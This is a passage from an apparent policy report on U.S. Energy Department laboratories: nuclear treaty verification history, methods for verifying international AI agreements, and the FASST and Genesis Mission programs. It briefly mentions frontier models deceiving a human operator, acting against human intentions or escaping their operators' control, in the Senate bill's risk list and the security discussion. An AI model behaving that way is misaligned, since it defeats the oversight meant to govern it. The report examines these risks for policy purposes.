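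The result was a series of satellites called Vela. Los Alamos designed their sensors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, and Sandia designed the electronics that processed the sensors' signals, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). The Defense Department's research agency ran the program, and the Air Force oversaw the satellites' design and launch.

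In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *Cold War watchmen* (Grant, 2020) quotes a retired Los Alamos physicist as saying that President Kennedy had trouble getting agreement on a ban "until he had assurances that it could be monitored". The first two Vela satellites went up a week after the treaty took effect. Two years later Vela's scientists published details of the instruments and some of their data so that Soviet physicists could see that the satellites would detect a test. Because Vela measured radiation from far away, it could detect a forbidden test without access to Soviet territory and without exposing other secrets.

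The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because seismometers could not always tell one from an earthquake. Only site visits could settle doubtful cases, and each side feared or hoped that the visits would be useful for spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and the laboratories could not make those judgments.

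### Measuring explosions at each other's test sites

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. It did not take effect until December 1990, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure a test's yield. The same bomb produces stronger seismic waves in some kinds of rock than in others, so estimates from distant seismometers could be far off.

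The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measured the size of a nuclear explosion from close by. *Test ban compliance* describes how technicians buried a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed and short-circuited the cable, and the rate at which the cable got shorter indicated the explosion's size.

In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to help settle the dispute. That December, the governments agreed to test both sides' methods on actual nuclear explosions. Soviet and American scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September. President Reagan said he hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

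The experiment worked, and the final treaty gave each country the right to use a cable to measure any of the other's tests with a planned size above 50 kilotons. The cable recorded only the shock wave in the surrounding rock, so visitors could learn the size of an explosion without seeing how the other side had built the bomb. *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of the project, quotes the leader of the Soviet technical team in Nevada, who thought the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the procedures.

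### Watching a missile factory's gate

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had made the banned SS-20, was still making a permitted long-range missile that looked a lot like it. The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory's gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

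At Votkinsk the Americans had an X-ray machine, CargoScan, that imaged missiles inside the railcars carrying them out. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it was the only part of the verification system to run late, and Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that the treaty could not be verified. An inspection history on the FAS website recounts that the Soviet side objected to how the machine would work, and that the two governments agreed on technical changes before it started operating in March 1990. CargoScan could still do what the treaty required after these changes.

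The inspectors could check what left the factory without going inside to see how workers made it. Sandia developed much of the equipment for the gate, but the inspectors worked for the Defense Department. Both countries' monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired.

### Information barriers

Warheads are harder to check than missiles. An inspector can measure the radiation from a container to check whether it holds plutonium from a weapon, but a full set of measurements might reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier avoids this by taking the measurements inside a shielded device and showing the inspector only a yes-or-no result.

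From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, worked on devices for checking nuclear material under the Trilateral Initiative. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that American experts demonstrated one at Los Alamos in June 1999. The device checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount of it, and it showed the answers with red and green lights.

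In August 2000, a team from Los Alamos, Livermore and Pacific Northwest showed Russian visitors a system that could examine a classified part from an American nuclear weapon. In about an hour, it checked six properties, including whether the part held more than 500 grams of plutonium and whether it was roughly symmetrical. If anyone opened the enclosure, a safety circuit would cut the power, erasing the measurements from memory.

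The host must be sure that such a device leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its green light is accurate, so each side may distrust a device that the other built. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, still listed this among the unresolved problems in 2014, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

The project ended for political rather than technical reasons. In 2002, new administrations in Washington and Moscow declared it a success and closed it, leaving governments to negotiate agreements with the IAEA, which they never did. Russia later built a similar device with American funding and demonstrated it at the weapons center in Sarov in 2009.

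### A warhead test that never records the secret

Another approach is to avoid measuring anything secret. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, three researchers from Princeton University, Microsoft and the Department's Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory proposed a version for warheads. Two years later, a team from Princeton and the laboratory tested it on metal cubes with funding from NNSA. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment.

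The test fires neutrons through an object at detectors that form a bubble for some of the neutrons that hit them. Suppose the beam makes 1,200 bubbles in an empty detector when nothing is in the way, and 400 when a genuine warhead is. Before the inspector arrives, the owner puts 800 bubbles in the detector. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 1,200, the same number the beam would make in an empty detector with nothing in the way, so the inspector learns nothing about the 400. A fake that let through a different number of neutrons would give a different total.

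The owner could cheat by preparing a detector to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns detectors to objects, one of which is a warhead the inspector trusts, perhaps because it came off a deployed missile. Suppose nine of ten objects are fakes, and the owner has prepared nine of the ten sets of detectors to match them. There is a one in ten chance that the only set prepared for a real warhead is assigned to the real warhead, so that everything matches. If it isn't, and the test misses a mismatch one time in ten, the cheating goes undetected another 9 percent of the time. The owner's total chance of success is 19 percent, and a second independent round would reduce it to less than 4 percent.

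In the experiment, the real pattern of cubes looked the same as an empty beam. The team easily detected fakes in which it had swapped, added or removed steel cubes. A fake with one aluminum cube in place of a steel one was closer to the limit of detection, since chance alone would produce such a result about 1.3 percent of the time. The experiment did not test a warhead or plutonium. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) lists open problems, including how to fire neutrons safely at a real weapon and how inspectors could confirm that the reference warhead is real. Sandia has since developed another zero-knowledge method, CONFIDANTE, which needs no detectors prepared with secret data, according to R&D World.

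### Expertise without a treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Under the treaty, Defense Department inspectors used Sandia-designed radiation detectors to confirm that objects at Russian bases were not nuclear. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

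*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue under way. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November, but that agreement falls far short of a treaty with inspections.

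The laboratories still work in this field. Los Alamos puts sensors for detecting nuclear explosions on every GPS satellite, and NNSA pays for them. *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* is a study of gate monitoring by Livermore, Sandia and the Y-12 factory with partners in South Korea and Australia. But verification takes inspection experience as well as equipment design. Few younger staff can have helped to prepare an inspection in Russia, and the people who worked on the Trilateral Initiative are mostly near retirement or past it, so the Department's head start in verification is probably shrinking.

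### What an AI agreement might limit

An agreement could limit who may own AI chips, how many they may own, and where they may keep them. It could limit training runs, most simply by banning or licensing those above some number of operations. Or it could limit deployment, for example by requiring tests to show that a model's risks are manageable before countries release it widely. Some proposals would also restrict research. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a narrower idea, that countries track the computing used for military AI roughly as they now track nuclear material.

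*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four would prohibit training runs above a specific size, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest limit is a hundredth of the usual threshold in American bills. Seven of the eight proposals include inspectors at data centers, and seven include a registry of where chips are. Only three would have inspectors check declared training runs by repeating parts of them.

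Baker concluded in a 2023 study that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on training that uses thousands of chips need not be harder than the problems nuclear negotiators had already managed. The preparation would include developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and setting up a partial inspection system early so that governments could expand it quickly if they wanted to.

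*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out a detailed verification plan with six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several layers at once. But much of this technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined government.

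Published work by the laboratories on verifying AI agreements is hard to find, though some of their work may be classified. Most public proposals have come from universities and nonprofit groups.

### Matching the techniques to the tasks

Nuclear inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers so they can later tell whether anyone has opened them. Seals would work about as well on AI chips that a country had agreed to switch off or store. They would be less useful on chips in use, because a country could run forbidden training on them without tampering with the hardware.

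Gate monitoring could be used at chip factories, which resemble Votkinsk because the products that matter leave through a few known exits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the special memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data center.

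A data center also has a kind of gate, the connection between its computers and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the traffic there. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from data, and any change to the data would change the number. If the operator later handed over records of what the chips had done, inspectors could check them against the fingerprints. The method provides evidence of what a data center did but does not determine whether the work was allowed.

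Managed access lets inspectors enter a sensitive site under rules that protect its secrets. The host might cover some equipment, choose the route, or let inspectors see only randomly chosen rooms. Britain and Norway studied this for warhead dismantlement, in what the UK government (2010) called the first such research between a country with nuclear weapons and one without them. The same rules could apply in a data center, where the host might hide other customers' machines.

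*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something governments could do now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates it as well established but invasive and compares it with less intrusive methods. For example, an auditor could direct someone with a camera through the building, or a trusted server could time a chip's reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server.

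The laboratories' work on information barriers is probably their most relevant experience. Inspectors who wanted to check a training run might need the model's weights, its training data and the company's code, and no company or government would hand these to a rival. A sealed computer could instead repeat a sample of the training, compare the result with the company's records and show only whether they matched. As with the plutonium detectors, neither side would trust a computer that the other had built. Computers that run AI are also far more complicated than the boxes Los Alamos built, which ran on software small enough to fit on a floppy disk.

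Some proposals protect secrets much less. *Article IX* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* would have officials compile what they learn into reports and keep as much of it confidential as possible. These officials would see the secrets and promise not to repeat them, which a government is unlikely to accept for its military AI.

The zero-knowledge proofs proposed for verifying warheads came from computing, and ordinary software can already use them to prove that small calculations were done correctly. Proving a whole frontier training run would probably take far more computing than the run itself, so for now inspectors would have to rely on checking samples.

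The 1988 experiment may be the most useful model. The United States and China could each run a training job of known size in one of their own data centers while the other side tried to measure it. They could do this before agreeing on any limits, and both would learn which methods worked and what information they revealed. The nuclear version took only eight months from agreement to the first explosion.

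### How many chips to inspect

If a country has declared a million AI chips and uses 1 percent of them for forbidden training, an inspector who checks one chip at random has a 99 percent chance of missing the cheating. The chance of missing it in n random checks is 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent for 299 chips. An inspector who checks 299 chips therefore has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The required sample would be practically the same for ten million chips, because it depends almost entirely on the misused share.

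One percent of a million is 10,000 chips, which would be a serious violation. If they were H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip first sold in 2022, and ran at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 116 days. Checking 299 chips is therefore useful for so little effort, if the limit is as high as 10^26 operations.

A stricter limit requires much more inspection. Training a model with 10^24 operations in the same 116 days would take only 100 H100s, or 0.01 percent of the million. The inspector would have to check about 30,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding one of the 100.

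The calculation also assumes that the inspector can recognize any misused chip. If the misused chips did forbidden work only half the time, the inspector would need to check 598 chips instead of 299. If the operator had an hour's warning, it could stop the forbidden work, and even a check of every chip might find nothing. Reliable records would solve much of this problem, because an inspector with fingerprints of everything a data center had done could check random hours from the past year, which the operator could no longer change.

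### When the cheater hides a whole site

Random sampling only works if every chip could be picked. An inspector chooses from a list of declared chips, and a country that hides a data center leaves its chips off the list. If the 10,000 misused chips were in a secret building, the inspector could check all 990,000 declared ones and still find nothing. Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons program this way before 1991, while the IAEA was regularly inspecting the material Iraq had declared.

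Inspectors would need another way to find the building. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well satellites, aircraft and electricity records could find sites of different sizes, measured by how many H100s would do the same work.

| H100s, or equivalent | Power | What an observer might notice | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
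| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the computers fit in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In a single study, a program for spotting data centers in satellite images found all of those above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a country could also disguise a large site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

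Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that about a million advanced AI chips may be unaccounted for. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million such chips to the companies that own them, and many of the rest also have known owners. If one country had a tenth of the unaccounted-for chips in secret data centers, it could complete the 10^26-operation run in less than two weeks.

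Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the number of missing chips from growing, but it would not account for chips that companies have already sold. High limits on training are therefore the easiest to verify, because only very large sites can break them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts the same weakness in its proposals for reviewing training methods and data, which inspectors could apply only to chips they already monitor.

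### What does not carry over

The laboratories' detectors rely on the recognizable pattern of radiation that plutonium gives off, but a chip gives off much the same heat whether it is training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. Power use and network traffic may help inspectors tell these activities apart, but an operator who knows what the inspectors are looking for could disguise both.

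Speed is another problem. A missile factory needs months or years to change what it makes, so even a slow inspection system can catch the change. Software can change in minutes, and a country can copy a finished model almost as quickly. Daley argues that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it ends can report it but can't give warning, because the model already exists. He wants checks during training and a quick way to demand an explanation.

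Nuclear limits also stay effective for longer than limits on training operations. A 150-kiloton test was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed limit on training operations allows better models as training methods improve. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and with each reduction, smaller hidden sites would be large enough to break it.

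Most data centers belong to private companies and do many kinds of work at once. The same building might serve banks, researchers and an intelligence agency. Inspections can cover private sites, as they did at the company-owned plant in Magna and as they do at commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention also lets countries demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none had done so by 2021, according to the sources that Baker and colleagues cite.

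Daley worries that these problems could make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see. The other side then becomes less certain that that government is complying, and politicians who dislike the agreement can use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools can also make this worse, because they can extract more secrets from the same inspection records. He also points out that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win. A country that expects a permanent lead in AI may not want any agreement, however good the verification is.

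### Who should lead the verification work

The strongest argument for the laboratories is their experience with verification between governments that distrust each other. Their staff have built devices that had to be acceptable to a suspicious foreign government, and have looked for ways such a government might cheat. Few people at AI companies have done either. The laboratories also have staff with security clearances, and they sell no chips or models that inspections would affect. They could use their large AI computers for exercises in which one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it.

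The case against the national laboratories is that other organizations have the knowledge most needed for AI. Nvidia and AMD design the chips and write the software that controls them, so they know best whether someone could fool a security feature. Cloud companies know what normal activity in a data center looks like. Intelligence agencies are responsible for finding hidden sites, which may well decide whether an agreement can work at all. The Commerce Department is already responsible for tracking chip exports. Daley's list of who would carry out much of an agreement includes AI companies, cloud providers, chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies, but not nuclear weapons laboratories.

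The nuclear cases are better evidence for making the Department of Energy a supplier of technology and advice than for making it the lead agency. The Defense Department ran Vela, supplied the inspectors at Votkinsk and carried out the New START inspections. The State Department and the White House led most of the negotiations. Energy's laboratories, and those of the Atomic Energy Commission before it, made the sensors and advised the diplomats. This arrangement worked well for decades without giving the laboratories control of the policy.

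An AI agreement could use the same arrangement as nuclear arms control, with the laboratories designing information barriers and testing them against cheating while another agency ran the inspections. The Department would have a better claim to lead if the agreement covered AI used in nuclear weapons programs, where inspectors might come across Restricted Data. For an agreement on commercial chips and training runs, the laboratories would first need to learn a lot from chipmakers.

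## The 2023 to 2024 plan for government-built frontier AI, FASST

In 2023 and 2024 the laboratories wanted Congress to pay them to build frontier AI themselves, through a program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). This was a much bigger job than testing models or checking treaty compliance. Of the five roles, FASST was mainly a bid for the builder role.

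### How the plan developed

The idea came from the laboratories' researchers, who held workshops on AI in 2019 and published a report in 2020. The field moved so fast that the laboratories organized a second series in 2022, with guidance from the Office of Science and NNSA. Well over a thousand researchers took part in the two rounds. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, Argonne National Laboratory's report on the second series, came out in 2023. Its organizers included Jason Pruet of Los Alamos and Rick Stevens, who headed computing at Argonne and became the plan's main advocate.

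The organizers described six uses of AI: standing in for slow simulations, drawing together scientific knowledge, working backward from a desired property to a material that has it, controlling complex machines such as reactors, running robotic laboratories, and writing software. None of the six was testing other people's models, although the organizers thought the Department's resources suited it to dealing with the risks of chatbots. They argued that the government should do the work because companies and the military were making most of the dramatic progress, with aims that only partly matched the Department's.

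In July 2023 Stevens, the main advocate of the plan for the Department to build AI, took part in a briefing that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had organized for the whole Senate. He then told a Department advisory committee that the program could be several times the size of the Exascale Computing Project, which cost $1.8 billion. According to Taylor, he also said that some other agency should probably lead the monitoring and regulation of AI.

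In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Department to build foundation models for science, energy and security. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The order provided no new money. The Department announced FASST on May 7, 2024, and on July 16 the Department of Energy (2024) published a roadmap in which it promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems".

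### The four parts

The four parts of FASST were data, computing, models and applications. On May 29, 2024, Stevens (2024) gave the Department's computing advisers five-year targets for each part in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*. The costs below come from *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, slides dated January 23, 2025, by Adolfy Hoisie of Brookhaven National Laboratory (Hoisie, 2025).

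| Part | Target | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 trillion tokens of training data over five years | $700 million |
| Computing | 20 exaflops of AI computing in fiscal 2026, rising to 1,000 in 2030 | $1 billion |
| Models | 3 models in fiscal 2026, rising to 12 in 2030 | $500 million |
| Applications | 10 in fiscal 2026, rising to 60 in 2030 | $200 million |

The data part would have converted hundreds of petabytes of the Department's scientific data into a form models could train on. The target was about 67 times the 15 trillion tokens that Stevens estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because most of the Department's tokens would have been measurements and simulation results, such as 100 trillion from particle accelerators. A model may learn much less from a token of sensor readings than from a token of text. Stevens warned that slow data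 preparation would hold up everything else.

Under the computing part, the Department would have bought new machines for training and running models, separate from its general supercomputers. Without them, Stevens told the committee, building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale machines. The 2030 target, which looked enormous in 2024, is about the peak training speed that Nvidia's ratings imply for Solstice, a single machine now planned for Argonne.

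With the money for models, the laboratories would have trained about ten a year. Stevens gave 11 examples for fields such as materials, particle physics and the electric grid, including one that would combine results from the others. He estimated that each model would need about 100 people and the whole program about 2,000 more staff, according to AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). One of his slides listed the 327 people who worked on Llama 3, Meta's family of models, so 100 may have been too few for a model at that scale.

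The applications part would have adapted the models to particular jobs. Stevens expected about 200,000 researchers to use the models every day once they were built, but his schedule provided for only 20,000 active users in 2030.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

On July 10, 2024, Senators Murkowski and Manchin introduced the bill that would have written FASST into law. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in separate appropriations acts.

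Under the U.S. Senate bill, the program had the same four parts. The Department would also have set up at least eight AI centers at national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, and trained at least 500 new researchers.

The bill's risk program was the part closest to frontier AI security. Under it, the Secretary of Energy would have evaluated and reduced the risks of AI systems, after consulting the Secretaries of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security and the heads of the intelligence community and the NSA. This work would have included drawing up a list of dangerous abilities that covered at least producing classified information, helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, writing malware, undermining public trust, deceiving a human operator, and acting alone against human intentions.

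That covers most of what people worry about in frontier models, including loss of control. But the bill gave the Department no power to delay a release, and it did not require companies to submit models, so the Department could have tested their models only if the companies agreed.

The House bill of September 18, 2024, authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the Senate bill's yearly figure. FedScoop reported that its sponsors were Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, and Brandon Williams, a New York Republican. Williams later became NNSA's administrator. The House bill used neither the name FASST nor the word "frontier", and it required two research institutes, compared with eight centers in the Senate bill. In place of the Senate's risk program, it called for some research on AI risks, a list of those relevant to the Department, and a review of the Department's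 own policies.

### What "frontier" meant

The Senate bill defined frontier AI as the unexplored leading edge of research, including models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that test would exclude any model as soon as someone built it. The definition also included any model with more than a trillion parameters (also called weights). That threshold is at least measurable, but a badly trained model could meet it.

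The bill oddly defined a foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and is good, or easily made good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The drafters seem to have taken this from Biden's executive order, which used nearly the same words to identify models that the government should watch. Because the bill also directed the Department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, read literally it directed the Department to build dangerous ones. The drafters can't have intended that, but they had evidently not separated the models the Department would build from those it would guard against.

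The planners also mixed two kinds of model. A scientific model learns from measurements or simulations and does one kind of job. One of Stevens's examples, MACE-MP-0, learned from a database of materials and predicts how atoms behave in substances from ice to battery parts. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text and code and can attempt almost anything people do with words.

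When the Department announced FASST, officials described something closer to scientific models. Deputy Secretary Turk imagined a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", and Helena Fu told Axios that the new models would not necessarily be the kind that gives travel recommendations. But a diagram in Stevens's slides showed large models for open science and for national security whose training data included news, history and law. These models would have overlapped heavily with the companies' models.

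Glenn Lockwood, who had left a Department laboratory for the AI industry, objected to this confusion in November 2024 in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024). He wrote that Department experts would propose trillion-parameter models on one slide and then cite successes with models of a few billion parameters, which take a couple of hours to train.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual legal threshold for a frontier model. A model with three billion parameters and a trillion tokens would need 5,000 times fewer. At a sustained 10^19 operations a second, a machine would take 104 days to train the larger model and half an hour to train the smaller one.

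The laboratories had a strong case for building small scientific models, since they had the data, the scientists and big enough computers, but a much weaker case for building large general-purpose models. The small models can raise security problems too, especially in biology, but bills on frontier AI are mostly about the large ones.

### AI for security work and the security of AI

"Security" in FASST's name mostly meant using AI for the Department's own security work, such as modernizing the nuclear stockpile, detecting the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting the electric grid. This differs from making sure a company's new model does not help terrorists or escape its operators' control.

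The planners paid little attention to that second job. Stevens's yearly schedule had targets for models, applications, computing and users, but none for testing models from outside the Department. He put his slides on AI risks in a backup section, and he complained near the start that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks and neglected its advantages. Hoisie's budget had no separate line for risk work. Even if Congress had funded the whole program, it might have been little better able to judge new models from OpenAI or Google.

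Supporters did see a connection between the two jobs. Stevens argued that regulators would need experts independent of the industry, and that the Department could supply them as a "trusted neutral party". Fu said the program would also develop models to study how they work and what makes them trustworthy. Someone who has trained a large model probably understands other people's models better, and can study the kind of training data that companies keep private. That is a decent argument for training a few models for research, but such research doesn't require a dozen a year, and training them would not have given the Department access to the companies' models.

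### The claim that government was behind

In its fact sheet, the Department warned that parts of the government's AI capabilities "currently lag industry while foreign adversaries are investing" on a large scale, according to *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024). Stevens said companies were interested in AI for science but had told the laboratories that they could not afford to do it. At the September 2024 hearing of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Manchin showed a chart that gave China 37 percent of the world's high-quality research papers on AI and the United States 13 percent. But a count of papers is a poor guide to which country has the best models, and Stevens described the United States in his slides as the clear leader in commercial AI. AMD, Intel and three other technology companies wrote in support of the bill, though some of them could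 have sold machines to the program.

The government lagged industry, but that could equally be a reason to use the companies' models. Lockwood pointed out that Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 54 days, and he estimated that Frontier would need three to six months with no other users. His estimate holds up, because the run would take about 37 days at the speed Frontier reaches on the low-precision benchmark, and real training usually runs well below benchmark speed. He added that larger general models had consistently beaten smaller language models tuned for a particular field, so the laboratories might take all that time and still end up with a worse model than they could buy.

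Lockwood also doubted that the Department could keep up. The Department asked for bids to build Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the TOP500 in June 2022. xAI and Nvidia had recently taken an exascale machine from its first rack to its first job in under three weeks. The AI companies also did not need the Department's money or help. He advised the Department to use their models to generate training data for small scientific models, and to train those on its own computers. Lockwood worked in the industry he was recommending, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the laboratories' difficulties with a model of that size.

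Other doubts were about money. The Department had asked for $455 million for AI in fiscal 2025, 53 percent more than it spent in 2023. Divyansh Kaushik, who also warned about putting classified data into a single model, called that a starting point and thought the program would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Dan Reed, who chaired the Department's computing advisory committee, had said in 2023 that only an emergency appropriation could work, because budget caps allowed growth of about 1 percent.

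### What became of it

The House science committee approved its bill on September 25, 2024, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate energy committee approved a rewritten version of the other bill on November 19, and the text that Congress published kept FASST and the definition of frontier AI. Neither bill reached a vote of the full chamber, and both died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Manchin left the Senate.

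FASST therefore had a roadmap but no money of its own when President Trump took office on January 20 and revoked Biden's executive order. Three days later, Hoisie's slides showed the four-part budget twice, the second time with question marks in place of the amounts. The slides also outlined a "FASST 2.0" whose list of goals began with nuclear threats and deterrence.

The first step in the new outline was to give the Department's scientists access to the leading AI models. The laboratories would then measure how well commercial models did on the Department's problems and use the results to decide where to spend. They were already planning a session on February 28 at which 1,000 scientists would try OpenAI's leading model. Eight months after Stevens presented his targets, at least some of the planners favored something close to what Lockwood had advised. A week after Hoisie's slides, OpenAI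 announced that it would install a model at Los Alamos.

The Trump administration did not continue FASST, and in November 2025 it started the Genesis Mission, which Lockwood describes as its replacement. The Department of Energy's old web address for FASST now leads to its general page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which does not mention the program.

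## The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363, which he signed on November 24, 2025. It gave the Department the large AI program that FASST's supporters had failed to get from Congress. The Mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, the Department has paid for much of the program from existing budgets. The main question for deciding who should lead on frontier AI security is whether the order also made the Department responsible for the risks of models that private companies build.

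### Doubling scientific productivity

The Mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a Department press release, as AIP reported. The goal is not in the order itself, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). By June 2026 Darío Gil, the Department's under secretary for science, was applying the goal to all American research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

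Doubling productivity in ten years would take growth of about 7.2 percent a year. The Department does not seem to have published a productivity measure or a baseline, so it may be impossible to tell in 2035 whether the Mission has succeeded. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead gives the goal as doubling research output. A country that doubled both its research spending and its output would meet that goal without becoming more productive.

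### The Platform and the people in charge

The order's main task for the Secretary of Energy is to build and run the American Science and Security Platform. It has six parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for simulations and for training and running models
- AI agents and other software that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research steps
- predictive models, simulations and design tools
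- foundation models for particular scientific fields
- government, company and public datasets, plus artificial data from the Department's computers
- laboratory and factory equipment that AI can help to run

The parts are supposed to work together in a "closed-loop" system, as the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls it. To find a new alloy, for example, an AI agent might propose 10,000 candidates, and a predictive model might reject all but 50. A supercomputer would simulate those, and a robotic laboratory would make and measure the best five. The measurements would go back into the dataset, and the model would learn from them before the next round.

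FASST included most of these parts, but its planners wanted the laboratories to train about ten large models a year. The Genesis Mission relies more on the companies' models. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describe its modeling work as combining "frontier industry capability with DOE-specific expertise". This is fairly close to what Lockwood recommended in 2024.

Under the order, the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for the Mission within the Department and may appoint a political official to run it day to day. Wright chose Gil, a former head of research at IBM. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has "general leadership" of the whole Mission and coordinates the other agencies. The technical director is Brian Spears of Livermore, and his deputy is Rick Stevens, the main advocate of FASST. The Department therefore answers to a White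 House official for the national program, even in AI for science.

The order gave the Secretary a series of deadlines.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing available from the government and companies |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22, 2026 | Review laboratories and factories that AI could help to run |
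| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026, then yearly | Report to the President |

The Department announced 26 challenges in February, and the list had grown to 33 by July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

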